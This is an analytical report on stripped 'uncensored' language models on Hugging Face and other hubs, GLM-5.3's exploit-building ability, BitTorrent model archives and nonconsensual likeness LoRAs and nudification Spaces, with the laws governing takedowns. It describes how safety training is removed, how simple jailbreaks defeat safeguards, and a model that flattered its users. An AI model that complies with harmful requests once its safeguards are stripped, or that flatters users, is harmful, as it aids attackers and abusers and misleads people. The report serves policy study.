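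Lin and colleagues tried to find those models by mapping 17,104 language models on Hugging Face, with links showing which model or dataset each one came from. If a model descends from an uncensored one and its maker trained it on a dataset of harmful answers, it is probably uncensored too, even if its page doesn't say so. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models and some datasets themselves, and used a program to classify the rest from the links.

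They tested 84 of the models that the program identified, and all 84 were uncensored. That result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3.5%, or roughly 400 of the 11,598 models, so the classification seems reliable. However, their definition of "uncensored" covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models. The most popular model in their count, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer published without safety training. Their total is a poor measure of how many models people have deliberately stripped of safety training.

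All of these numbers also count some models several times, because an uploader may publish a stripped model at full precision and volunteers may add GGUF versions in several sizes. More than half of the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were in GGUF format, which suggests that many were conversions for personal computers.

Even so, the number of abliterated models grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026, while the total number of models on Hugging Face only tripled, from about 700,000 in June 2024 to 2.1 million in January 2026. The 6,500 abliterated models in the July count were still only about 0.2% of the site's repositories.

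### How often stripped models comply

Removing the safeguards usually works. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* describes a test of 20 modified models on unsafe prompts, such as requests for election disinformation, instructions for crimes and ways around regulations. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified ones with 80.0%. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

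A counter-terrorism benchmark gave similar results in its pilot run in August 2026. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, including two with no safety training left, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The testers asked each question only once and did not press models that refused, so the ordinary models would probably have complied more often with a persistent user.

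Those ordinary models were not very safe. Across the whole pilot, about a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher, for requests with the same technical content. Someone willing to lie therefore has less to gain from a stripped model than the compliance rates suggest.

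The 80.0% figure measures how often the modified models answered, whether or not the answers were correct. A small model may give instructions that don't work. The danger depends on what the original model could do, which is why the GLM-5.3 case attracted more attention than the thousands of older models.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Anthropic, an American AI company, tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and compared it with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results of two tests on building exploits, programs that take control of a system through a flaw in its software.

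| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

The differences between the two models are small enough to be chance. The improvement over earlier models is clearer, because GLM-5.3's predecessor and an older Claude model both scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, a researcher spent less than an hour directing GLM-5.3 over the course of a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

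These tests ran in isolated, purpose-built environments. Real targets may have defences that would detect or stop an attack, so the success rates do not show how often GLM-5.3 would succeed against a company. But an attacker can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 12.2% chance of producing a working exploit and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one. In practice, some flaws are much harder to exploit than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one would help less.

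*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account, also examined GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time but failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic benefits from this comparison because it competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also examined GLM-5.3 that month and rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

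Removing the safeguards altogether cost about $1,200, according to Vonk, and the stripped model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. This changed less than it would have for a well-protected model, because an attacker could already get most of what they wanted from the original GLM-5.3 with simple techniques. The version that Hugging Face removed therefore mainly saved its users trouble. Most of the danger came from the original, which the removal did not affect.

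GLM-5.3 is unlikely to remain unusual. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays that small, hubs will receive stripped versions of open-weight models with similar ability within months of each advance in closed models.

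### How people use stripped models

Nobody can measure the use of stripped models directly, because they run on users' own computers and don't need an internet connection. Lin and colleagues looked for traces of them where people offer services or exchange advice. They searched seven directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, as well as 229 open-source programs on GitHub. The applications offered erotic role-play, uncensored chat, help with hacking and malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

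The researchers also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. This is good evidence that criminals are interested in these models, but it doesn't show how many crimes the models made possible. Much of the use was sexual, and not all of it was illegal.

The evidence about terrorism is thinner. WYSU mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. It also mentions a cybercrime forum user who recommended a stripping tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Both accounts rely on online posts. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counter-terrorism centre, worries more about encouragement than information. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to violent plans, which could push an isolated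 person further toward violence.

### Whether a hub should host them

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He told Stokel-Walker that this is different from making stripped models available to everyone on a large site. People who lack the skill or patience to alter a model can download a stripped one in a few clicks, and the hub stores and delivers the files for free.

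Supporters of hosting answer that many people need a model that doesn't refuse. Security staff have to study malicious code and write test attacks against their own systems, and commercial models sometimes refuse to help. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026 after commercial models had failed (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*; Fortune, 2026). That example supports open-weight models with few restrictions, but it doesn't show that defenders need stripped ones, because GLM-5.2 was Z.ai's regular release. Police could also use a stripped model to simulate a terrorist plot, and companies could use one to test filters meant to catch harmful text.

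Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, compares language models to search engines and sees their criminal use as a consequence of their being tools. He also objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone's models may discuss. He argues that if only powerful institutions have unrestricted models, they will keep their power over everybody else.

Weidmann says most demand for these models comes from legitimate research (reported by 何, 2026, in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). No count of users supports this, and the web applications that Lin and colleagues found suggest that entertainment and sex account for much of the demand. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, believes the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Woodward is less categorical and accepts that unrestricted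 models help security professionals investigate flaws.

The disagreement is partly about whether defenders could get the same benefits another way. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model, and those organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. This shows that restricted access can work for large organisations. A small security firm, or an independent researcher in a country Anthropic doesn't serve, may never be invited but can still use an open-weight model.

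Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". He would like to see something between a model that its developer fully controls and one with almost no limits. For instance, a security researcher might get a version that discusses malicious code but still refuses to help with biological weapons. Hubs can already do part of this by requiring users to apply for access to a repository. The International AI Safety Report, a review commissioned by the British government, mentions restricting access as an option for models trained for harmful purposes.

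The uploader decides how strictly to apply such a restriction. The abliterated GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face required users to accept conditions, but its uploader wants people to use the model and so has little reason to turn anyone away. For the most capable models, the hub would have to check applicants itself or rely on an organisation that can confirm they work in security.

### What a takedown achieves if people can remake the model

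Weidmann's tool can strip the safety training from a small model in a few minutes. If each of the 6,500 models in the July count took half an hour, ten computers could recreate all of them in two weeks. Large models would take longer, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that by 2024 a research team had removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

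Remade models would also be harder to recognise than exact copies, because removing the safety training from the same original again with slightly different settings produces a file with a new hash. A list of forbidden hashes would therefore block only exact copies. Comparing a new upload's weights with the original's could show that the two are related, but the hub would still have to run the model to find out whether it refuses harmful requests.

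Lin and colleagues estimate that installing a language model for such a test takes at least ten minutes. Hugging Face currently gains about 3,500 new repositories a day, so installing them all would occupy around 25 machines full-time. The work would be reduced because many repositories don't hold language models, but the largest models need far more than one ordinary machine. The hub could avoid most of the work by testing only models derived from a short list of highly capable ones.

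A takedown could still have some effect, because most people download ready-made models rather than make their own. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* also found that the most popular 5% of uploaders accounted for over 60% of downloads of modified models, so removing a few accounts would make these models noticeably less convenient to get. It is unknown how long this would last, because nobody has published download figures from before and after a removal, although Hugging Face could easily compare them.

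Takedowns would probably have the least effect on people who use the most dangerous models. Running a model as large as GLM-5.3 requires expensive hardware, and a group that can afford it can also afford $1,200 to remove the safeguards. A ban on ready-made versions would mostly affect people with small models and little technical knowledge. Some of them could still do harm, for example by writing convincing scam messages, but few could carry out the browser attacks that Anthropic demonstrated.

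For this reason, researchers have also looked for safeguards that survive editing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. A model that never learned the material can't reveal it, even if it no longer refuses to answer. Several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological weapons this way, though another attempt, on an OpenAI open-weight model, did not work.

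The method seems less suitable for removing hacking knowledge, because finding a flaw to repair it requires much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Removing that knowledge would also make the model worse for defenders and ordinary programmers. Casper and colleagues add that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make that training too costly for most people.

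Developers also have more options before a release than hubs have afterwards. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter its users, it restored the earlier version for everyone. It could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people downloaded more than three million times a month. Before publishing the weights, a developer can at least test how easily someone could remove the model's safety training.

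### Copies on other hubs and paid services

Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other hosting platforms. These platforms often import popular models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive, and uploaders want to reach as many people as possible. The researchers do not suggest that the models spread in response to takedowns.

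Some of these copies are very popular. In June 2026, one uploader's page on Ollama showed 672,800 downloads of a stripped version of DeepSeek-R1 and 175,300 of a stripped Qwen3. These are downloads, not people, and each total combines several sizes of the model. But they show that if Hugging Face removed every stripped model, many people would hardly notice, because their program downloads its models from somewhere else.

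*Uncensored AI in the Wild* calls Hugging Face the main place for uncensored models and plays down other hubs. It names Civitai, ModelScope and GitHub as alternatives but not Ollama, so it may have overlooked the hub that matters most for people with ordinary computers. It notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope. The study did not test how well this restriction works, but if ModelScope enforces it, ModelScope is stricter about these models than Hugging Face, even though it documents less malware scanning.

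Hubs cannot remove a model that a company offers only through its own servers. In September 2026, a start-up began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 that it had abliterated itself, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Customers send requests to the company's servers, and the company does not release the weights. It advertises the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents.

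Such services let customers use models too large for their own computers. They were still rare on mainstream marketplaces in October 2025. OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many companies, offered only one uncensored model among 529, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

A paid service is also easier to supervise than a downloaded model. Its operator has payment records and can usually see what customers ask for, so it can close the account of someone planning an attack. If it doesn't, authorities know whom to contact. Neither the hub nor the developer can see what a user does with a downloaded model. Stripped models may therefore do less harm through a responsible service than through a hub, but a service in a country with weak enforcement could offer them to anyone.

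### BitTorrent catalogues

Some people are already preparing for hubs to become stricter by using BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single company has to store it. A small torrent file contains the hashes for checking each piece. A server called a tracker helps people who want the file find those who have it. Users who keep sharing a complete copy are called seeders.

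One such project is LibreAGI, a members-only tracker for open-weight models. In *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, Alvy (2026) describes its aim as keeping copies of all open-weight models, especially those most at risk of disappearing. Members earn credit for sharing files, and the rate is four times higher if only one live copy remains. The site does not name its operators. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, first recorded the site on 1 November 2026, about a month after Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version. There is no evidence that the removal prompted the project, and its web address was already registered in 2023.

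LibreAGI's collection is small for its ambitions. 박 (2026), in *LibreAGI*, found 33 items in the catalogue of 30 November, totalling about 936 GB, which would fit on one ordinary hard drive. Of these, 23 were abliterated models, and 30 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. The abliterated models averaged 17 GB, small enough for a well-equipped personal computer.

The 33 items came from 30 repositories on Hugging Face. 박 checked all 30 on 1 December, and they were still online and open to anyone. So far LibreAGI has only duplicated models that people can get more easily from Hugging Face. The GLM-5.3 version removed in October came from a different repository, which is gone.

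LibreAGI's upload rules make it hard to save a model after a takedown. Members may submit only models from a public Hugging Face repository under one of three permissive licences, and every file must match a specific commit in that repository. If Hugging Face removes a model before anyone has submitted it, the moderators have nothing to check the files against. LibreAGI therefore depends on its members to guess which models Hugging Face will remove next.

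These rules give the copies better provenance than many uploads on ordinary hubs. For all 33 items, 박 confirmed that the file sizes and hashes matched the originals on Hugging Face. LibreAGI also labels files that can run code when loaded, such as pickle files and Python programs. The catalogue is digitally signed, but users get the key for checking the signature from the same website. Anyone who took over the site could replace both, so 박 recommends saving the current key now. A saved key will matter more if Hugging Face deletes an original, because the catalogue may then be the only public record of its hash.

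Closing LibreAGI would not necessarily end the sharing. Its public catalogue includes the data another tracker would need to recreate each torrent under the same identifier, so members who still had the files could reconnect there. While the site is running, people who aren't members would struggle to download anything, because the torrents restrict sharing programs to the site's own tracker.

A second catalogue, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, promises links "that can never be taken down". Its recent entries include ordinary models from Microsoft and Amazon as well as at least one stripped model. The promise is too strong, because a torrent link works only while at least one user's computer is sharing the file, and people tend to stop sharing large files that few others want. A hub can keep an obscure model available for years without any effort from its users.

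Volunteers using BitTorrent are more likely to preserve small stripped models than the largest ones, which only a few well-funded groups could store and run. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 TB at four bits per weight, more than the whole LibreAGI catalogue. It is unclear how many people share even the small models, because the public catalogue leaves out the number of live copies and 박 could not see the members' pages that show it.

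## Image models that undress real people: takedown under different laws

An image model can target one identifiable person, who may see the result and complain, whereas few people harmed by a stripped language model ever learn which model a criminal used. In May 2025 Civitai, the American hub for image models, announced a ban on all models of real people. Two months later, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

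### Add-on files for one face or one style

An image model turns a written description into a picture. It usually takes up several gigabytes, and few hobbyists could afford to train one. But a hobbyist can add a particular face or sexual style to an existing model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an add-on file that leaves the original weights unchanged.

If one layer of the model is a grid of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a file that could change every weight independently would need a million numbers. A LoRA file instead holds two narrow grids, one 1,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 1,000. Together they contain 16,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Multiplying them gives a full grid of changes, which the software adds to the original weights. The 8 is the rank. A low rank allows only fairly simple changes, but these are enough for one face because the original model can already draw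 people.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people before the ban, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded the models nearly 15 million times, and 96% of them depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, so ordinary people with a few photos online are at risk as well as celebrities.

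The files are also easy to copy. If each is 200 MB, 5,000 would fit on a one-terabyte drive. Like stripped language models, they contain no malware for scanners to flag.

Users can combine several add-ons with one model. One file may supply a woman's face and another a sexual pose, while someone else may have trained the underlying model on pornography. The face file may contain nothing sexual, and its uploader can say it is for fan art or satire. The vast majority of the models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted female celebrities, though two depicted a head of state, a plausible subject for satire.

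### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

Civitai had banned sexual images of real people by 2023 but still allowed models of them. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains why this rule achieved little. Civitai reviewed new images by hand if they came from models marked as depicting a real person, but uploaders did the marking, and those with bad intentions could leave it off. Anyone could also download a model and make the images at home, where Civitai's rules had no effect. The site also let users offer rewards for models of particular people.

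*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that 33,804 of the 221,304 Civitai models and add-ons it surveyed (15%) were flagged as depicting a real person. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned all models of real people the next month. 404 Media attributes the ban to payment processors, which did not want to be associated with such material. Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 models.

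Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before deleting their models. Other users had started organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, when it first signalled changes. They uploaded the models to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", so nobody browsing there could tell whom a file depicted. A separate website matched each file to its old name and sample images.

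That website could also identify a model by its SHA-256 hash, which Civitai had published for every file. Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and a 404 Media journalist used it to find the copies. Hugging Face could have compared the same list with the files it stores. Uploaders could get past this check by altering the files slightly, but the altered files would no longer match the hashes in the archive's index. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the copies.

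In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that advertised something at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. About 95% were LoRAs, and 41% were copies that one hub had taken from another. An archive site that publishes no content rules listed 997 models that Civitai had removed, and these were still available to anyone.

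Of the 23,947 models, 935 were likenesses of real people, far fewer than Wagner and Cetinic had found on Civitai alone. The ban explains part of the drop. But Wang and colleagues found models by searching for keywords and reading descriptions, so they would have missed likenesses published under generic names. The total of 23,947 also includes many models that harm nobody's privacy, such as pornographic cartoons and copies of film characters, so it is a poor measure of how many real people's likenesses are in circulation.

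Many of the archive site's files were on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 942 repositories held by 424 accounts. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content, but about 80% of these repositories had missing or empty descriptions. A hub could deal with 424 accounts by hand in a few days, but deleting whole repositories would also remove a lot of harmless material. Two of the repositories held the same 9,982 files, of which Wang and colleagues had identified only 365 as harmful. The hub could use file hashes to remove those 365 and leave the rest for review.

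Wang and colleagues also describe a "migration" from Civitai to the archive site on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers put their models. But the archive site contains only copies and links to copies, so a large number of entries on one day looks more like a bulk import by the archivists. Most of the models' makers may have had no part in it.

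In July 2025 Civitai also blocked visitors from the UK, citing the burden of complying with the Online Safety Act, which makes sites responsible for protecting users from illegal content and children from pornography. The block did not delete any models, and people in the UK could still reach the copies on Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face removed

A week after 404 Media's report, the copies were still online. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* (July 2025) described dozens of other models on the site whose file names showed they were for making pornographic images of celebrities. One, which sexualised a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been there for almost five months.

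Hugging Face replied that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and asked people to report anything they found. It did not say whether it was searching for such models itself. After Transformer sent the links, the company removed some but not all of the models and did not ban the people who had uploaded most of them. Transformer soon found more from the same accounts.

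Transformer's June 2026 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reports that one user offered more than a dozen LoRAs explicitly intended for making fake nude images of people in and around politics, including members of Congress and a senior judge. None had an age check. By then Hugging Face had removed some or all of the models from the users identified in 2025, including the model of the actress, but most of those users' accounts still existed. Hugging Face did not respond before publication.

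These models break Hugging Face's policy, which forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. It is less clear whether the policy covers a likeness model with a neutral name, because 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. The company could therefore remove an openly pornographic LoRA and leave up a neutrally named one that works just as well for the same purpose. Neither news organisation reports how often people downloaded the files.

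### Tools that need only one photo

A LoRA has to learn a person's face before imitating it. Newer image-editing models can start from a single photo, so an abuser no longer needs a separate file for each victim. Hugging Face runs many of these models on its own computers through Spaces, small applications that visitors can use in a web browser.

The European non-profit AI Forensics studied Spaces in June and July 2026. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports three separate tests, which news stories often treated as one.

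| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the models undress someone? | The nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest | Seven did so on a plain request |
| Do the Spaces have safeguards? | The most-liked Spaces in 14 categories, up to 100 in each | 3% checked the output; none checked the request or the photo |
| What do visitors ask for? | 1,081 different requests to the researchers' own Spaces in one week | 73% were sexual |

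In the first test, the researchers used an AI-generated picture of a woman and did not try to trick the models. Nine models are too few to show how image-editing models behave in general, but these were the ones visitors were most likely to come across. The researchers tested only the models, so a Space built on one of them could still have blocked the request with its own filter.

The second test found safeguards in only 3% of Spaces. A language model, GLM-5.2, checked the code of each Space that produced images or video for any moderation. The sample was nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter to Hugging Face from Senator Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so 3% is about 15. The language model may have misread some code, and it could not detect filters that ran elsewhere. Even if it missed as many safeguards as it found, about 94% of the Spaces would have had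 none. Safety filters were also rare in downloadable models. Wang and colleagues found them in only 45 of 1,141 complete models, and eight of those 45 included instructions for turning the filter off.

For the third test, the researchers published image-editing Spaces, not advertised for sexual use, that recorded each request and returned an error message. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise somebody in a photo, and 95% of those people were women. In 6.7%, or about 53 requests, the target was a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise nudity probably attract more such requests. The figure could also be too high for ordinary Spaces, since users who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again. The researchers kept no information about users, so they could not tell how many people had sent the requests.

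Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people. The rest appeared to involve ordinary people, although some of the photos may have been AI-generated. Removing every celebrity LoRA would do very little to protect these ordinary people.

Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted, according to the senator's letter, which cites the magazine WIRED. The company also said that it could not technically filter requests or scan images across the whole platform. That may be true of checking everything users do in 1.5 million Spaces, but a hub could test each image-editing Space when it is published and again after changes. AI Forensics' project page *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reported on 5 August that a prototype had automatically found Spaces that could produce such images. This shows that the approach is possible, but the page gives no error rate,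 so it is unclear how many harmless Spaces the prototype would flag.

### Whether a model is content or a tool

Hosts have long removed illegal pictures. Models are harder to moderate because, as Gorwa and Veale point out, they can be both content and tools. If a model can reproduce an illegal picture from its training data in response to a simple request, hosting the model is much like hosting the picture in a compressed file. But most models can make countless new pictures, most of them legal.

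Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub could remove a model: what its maker intended, how people have misused it, and what it can do. All three have problems when applied to likeness models.

- Intent is the easiest to judge, usually from the model's page. The archivists avoided this test by leaving the page blank.
- Misuse requires evidence from outside the hub. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a social network usually can't tell which file produced it.
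- Capability catches the most. Almost any likeness LoRA can produce sexual images with the right underlying model, so this test would also remove the ones people use for satire.

Civitai in effect replaced a rule about images with one about what models can produce. The new rule was much easier to enforce, since moderators only had to decide whether a model depicted a real person, but it also covered models that people used harmlessly.

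The drawback of a broad rule is clearest in politics. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that could make China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, citing a clause in the software's licence that banned political use. In 2021 Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice models for breaking Chinese law, but many stayed available in Europe. A woman's complaint about a fake nude and a government's complaint about satire both concern a likeness used without permission, so a hub that wants to treat them differently has to consider what the model is for.

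GitHub's experience shows that a clear rule isn't enough either. In 2019 it removed copies of a program that undressed women in photos, after user complaints and widespread public criticism. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

### What each law requires of a host

Most laws on fake nudes punish the person who makes or publishes an image, and may require a website to remove it. Only the newest ones deal with the software that produced the image.

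| Law | Does it cover the images? | Does it cover the model? | What it means for a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, if they are illegal under EU or national law | Only if another law makes the model illegal | Act quickly after learning of specific illegal content |
| EU AI Act ban, from 2 December 2026 | No, it covers the systems that make them | Yes, as part of a complete system; doubtful for a file alone | Unclear for a host that did not build the system |
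| US Take It Down Act | Yes | No | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request |
| UK offences in force in June 2026 | Yes | Possibly, if it makes sexual images of children | Remove illegal content it becomes aware of |
| UK ban on supplying nudification tools, passed but not in force in June 2026 | No | Yes, if it counts as such a tool | Possible criminal liability for supplying one |

The Digital Services Act applies to any host that serves users in the EU, wherever the company is based. It requires hosts to let people report illegal content. A host is not liable for what users upload until it knows about a specific item, and then it must act quickly. The law does not require it to search everything it stores. Platforms with over 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, but Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably too small for this rule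 to apply. Nvidia later put Hugging Face's users at 18 million worldwide, which is well below the threshold, although the Act counts users differently.

The Digital Services Act does not decide what is illegal. Until recently no EU law named nudification tools, and the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not mention them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that governments and the European Parliament each added a ban during negotiations in 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery (2026), the amended law took effect on 27 July and the ban on 2 December.

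The ban has two parts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*. The first covers AI systems intended to produce sexual images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The second covers systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider has not taken adequate safety measures. The second part fits what Bouchaud and Semenzin found well. If a plain request undresses someone and the Space has no filter, the provider would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

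The ban covers selling or supplying such systems in the EU, as well as using them, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. An open-source licence does not exempt a system. But the AI Act treats a model as a component, which becomes a system only when combined with other parts such as a user interface. A LoRA file on its own lacks those parts, while a Space has them. Stan (2026) makes the related point in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the tools do not need to be apps. The ban therefore leaves a gap for downloadable files, but it should apply to a Space, which is close enough to an app.

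It is less clear who would be responsible for a Space. The obvious candidate is the person who built it, but they may be anonymous and outside the EU. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the ban existed, considered whether a hub could count as a "distributor" under the AI Act. They warned that treating it as one would conflict with the rule that hosts are not liable for uploads they don't know about. They also noted that authorities enforcing the AI Act can order takedowns, which may be more practical.

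EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to set up a procedure for removing such images, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of a reported image. These rules don't apply to the model that generated the image, and another law, Section 230, protects hosts from most claims over what their users upload.

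The UK has gone further in restricting the tools themselves. By June 2026 it was illegal there to create or share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Parliament had also banned the supply of nudification tools, and a government proposal would let courts fine or imprison senior executives of companies that do not comply. The ban probably covers an openly pornographic LoRA, but a file that only reproduces someone's likeness could again be difficult to cover. An older British law on indecent images of children also covers "data" that someone can convert into such an image. Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would fit this definition.

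### One file in three countries

Suppose a man outside the EU and the US makes a LoRA of a Frenchwoman from her social media photos. He uploads it to an American hub under a meaningless name, with two fake nudes as samples. Somebody in France downloads the LoRA, makes more images and posts them on a social network. The woman finds the images and eventually the file.

The law helps her most with the images on the social network. Publishing sexual deepfakes without consent has been a crime in France since 2024, and French police can pursue the person who posted them. If she reports the images, the network must remove them or risk becoming liable under the Digital Services Act.

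She can send the American hub a request under the Take It Down Act to remove the two sample images. If the Act covers the hub, it then has 48 hours to remove them. Coverage seems likely because users upload nearly everything on the hub, although the Act's examples are images, videos and messages rather than models. The hub could comply by deleting the images and keeping the LoRA.

To get the LoRA itself removed, she has to rely on European law. The hub serves French users, so it must consider her report under the Digital Services Act. But she must show that the file is illegal, and the new AI Act ban may not apply to a LoRA on its own. Data protection law may offer a better argument. Gorwa and Veale explain that this law covers any information relating to an identifiable person, even false information, and the file exists only to reproduce her appearance. A court might well accept this argument,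 but the hub's moderators would have to decide first. The man who uploaded the file might tell them it was a harmless portrait model.

Even a French order might not remove the file everywhere. The hub could hide it from visitors in France and leave it available in other countries, much as Civitai blocked visitors from the UK without deleting its models. The uploader could also put a copy on another hub, and the woman would have to seek its removal again there. The uploader's country might have no law against what he did.

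If the man had put the LoRA in a Space, the AI Act ban would probably apply, and the hub could stop the Space at once because it runs on the hub's own computers. If the woman were British, the ban on supplying nudification tools, once in force, might cover the LoRA. If the images showed a child, hardly any host would wait for a legal argument before acting.

Her quickest option is probably to report the file for breaking the hub's own rules instead of making a legal claim. The sample images show what the model is for, so moderators should find the decision easy. If the uploader had left them out, the report might fail on a hub such as Hugging Face, which has no explicit ban on models that imitate a real person's likeness.

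### Payment companies, publicity and law

Payment companies prompted the largest of the main removals, and journalists prompted most of the others. No known court order or regulator's decision led to any of them.

| Removal | What prompted it | What was removed | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 2019 | Complaints from users and public criticism | Copies of a program that undressed women | Several copies were online in 2023 |
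| Civitai, May 2025 | Payment companies | At least 50,000 likeness models | Over 5,000 were on Hugging Face by July |
| Hugging Face, July 2025 | Links from journalists | Some of the models they reported | More from the same users stayed online |

Pressure from payment companies worked because Civitai's users are mostly individuals who pay small amounts by card, so losing card payments could have closed the site. Gorwa and Veale had predicted this kind of pressure in 2023. It is fast because no court has to decide whether the material is illegal, but it also gives private companies a say over lawful content. In August 2025 an association of American state attorneys general tried the same approach, asking Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop handling payments for services that make such images.

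The same pressure would probably affect Hugging Face less, because it earns money from businesses that pay for computing and other services. Makers of likeness models can also still earn money elsewhere after one hub removes their models. Wang and colleagues found that 43% of the outside links on harmful models' pages led to sites where people sell images, models or subscriptions. One group of 668 models, mainly pornography and fictional characters, was used to advertise a service with a price list and 914 completed commissions.

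Publicity has produced smaller and less consistent results at Hugging Face. The company mostly removed the files journalists had listed and left similar ones up, so victims without a journalist's attention may have been less likely to get files removed. In response to the AI Forensics study, Senator Hassan asked the company for answers by 20 August 2026. In France, the High Commissioner for Childhood referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator and the police service that handles reports of illegal content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

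Law may have contributed to these removals indirectly, since payment companies and hubs could see that governments were preparing stricter rules. The American law was signed in the same month that Civitai announced its ban, but it does not cover models, and 404 Media mentions only the payment processors as the cause. The clearest legal effect was Civitai's withdrawal from the UK, which cut off visitors there without changing what the site hosted. The EU's ban came too late to explain any of the removals.

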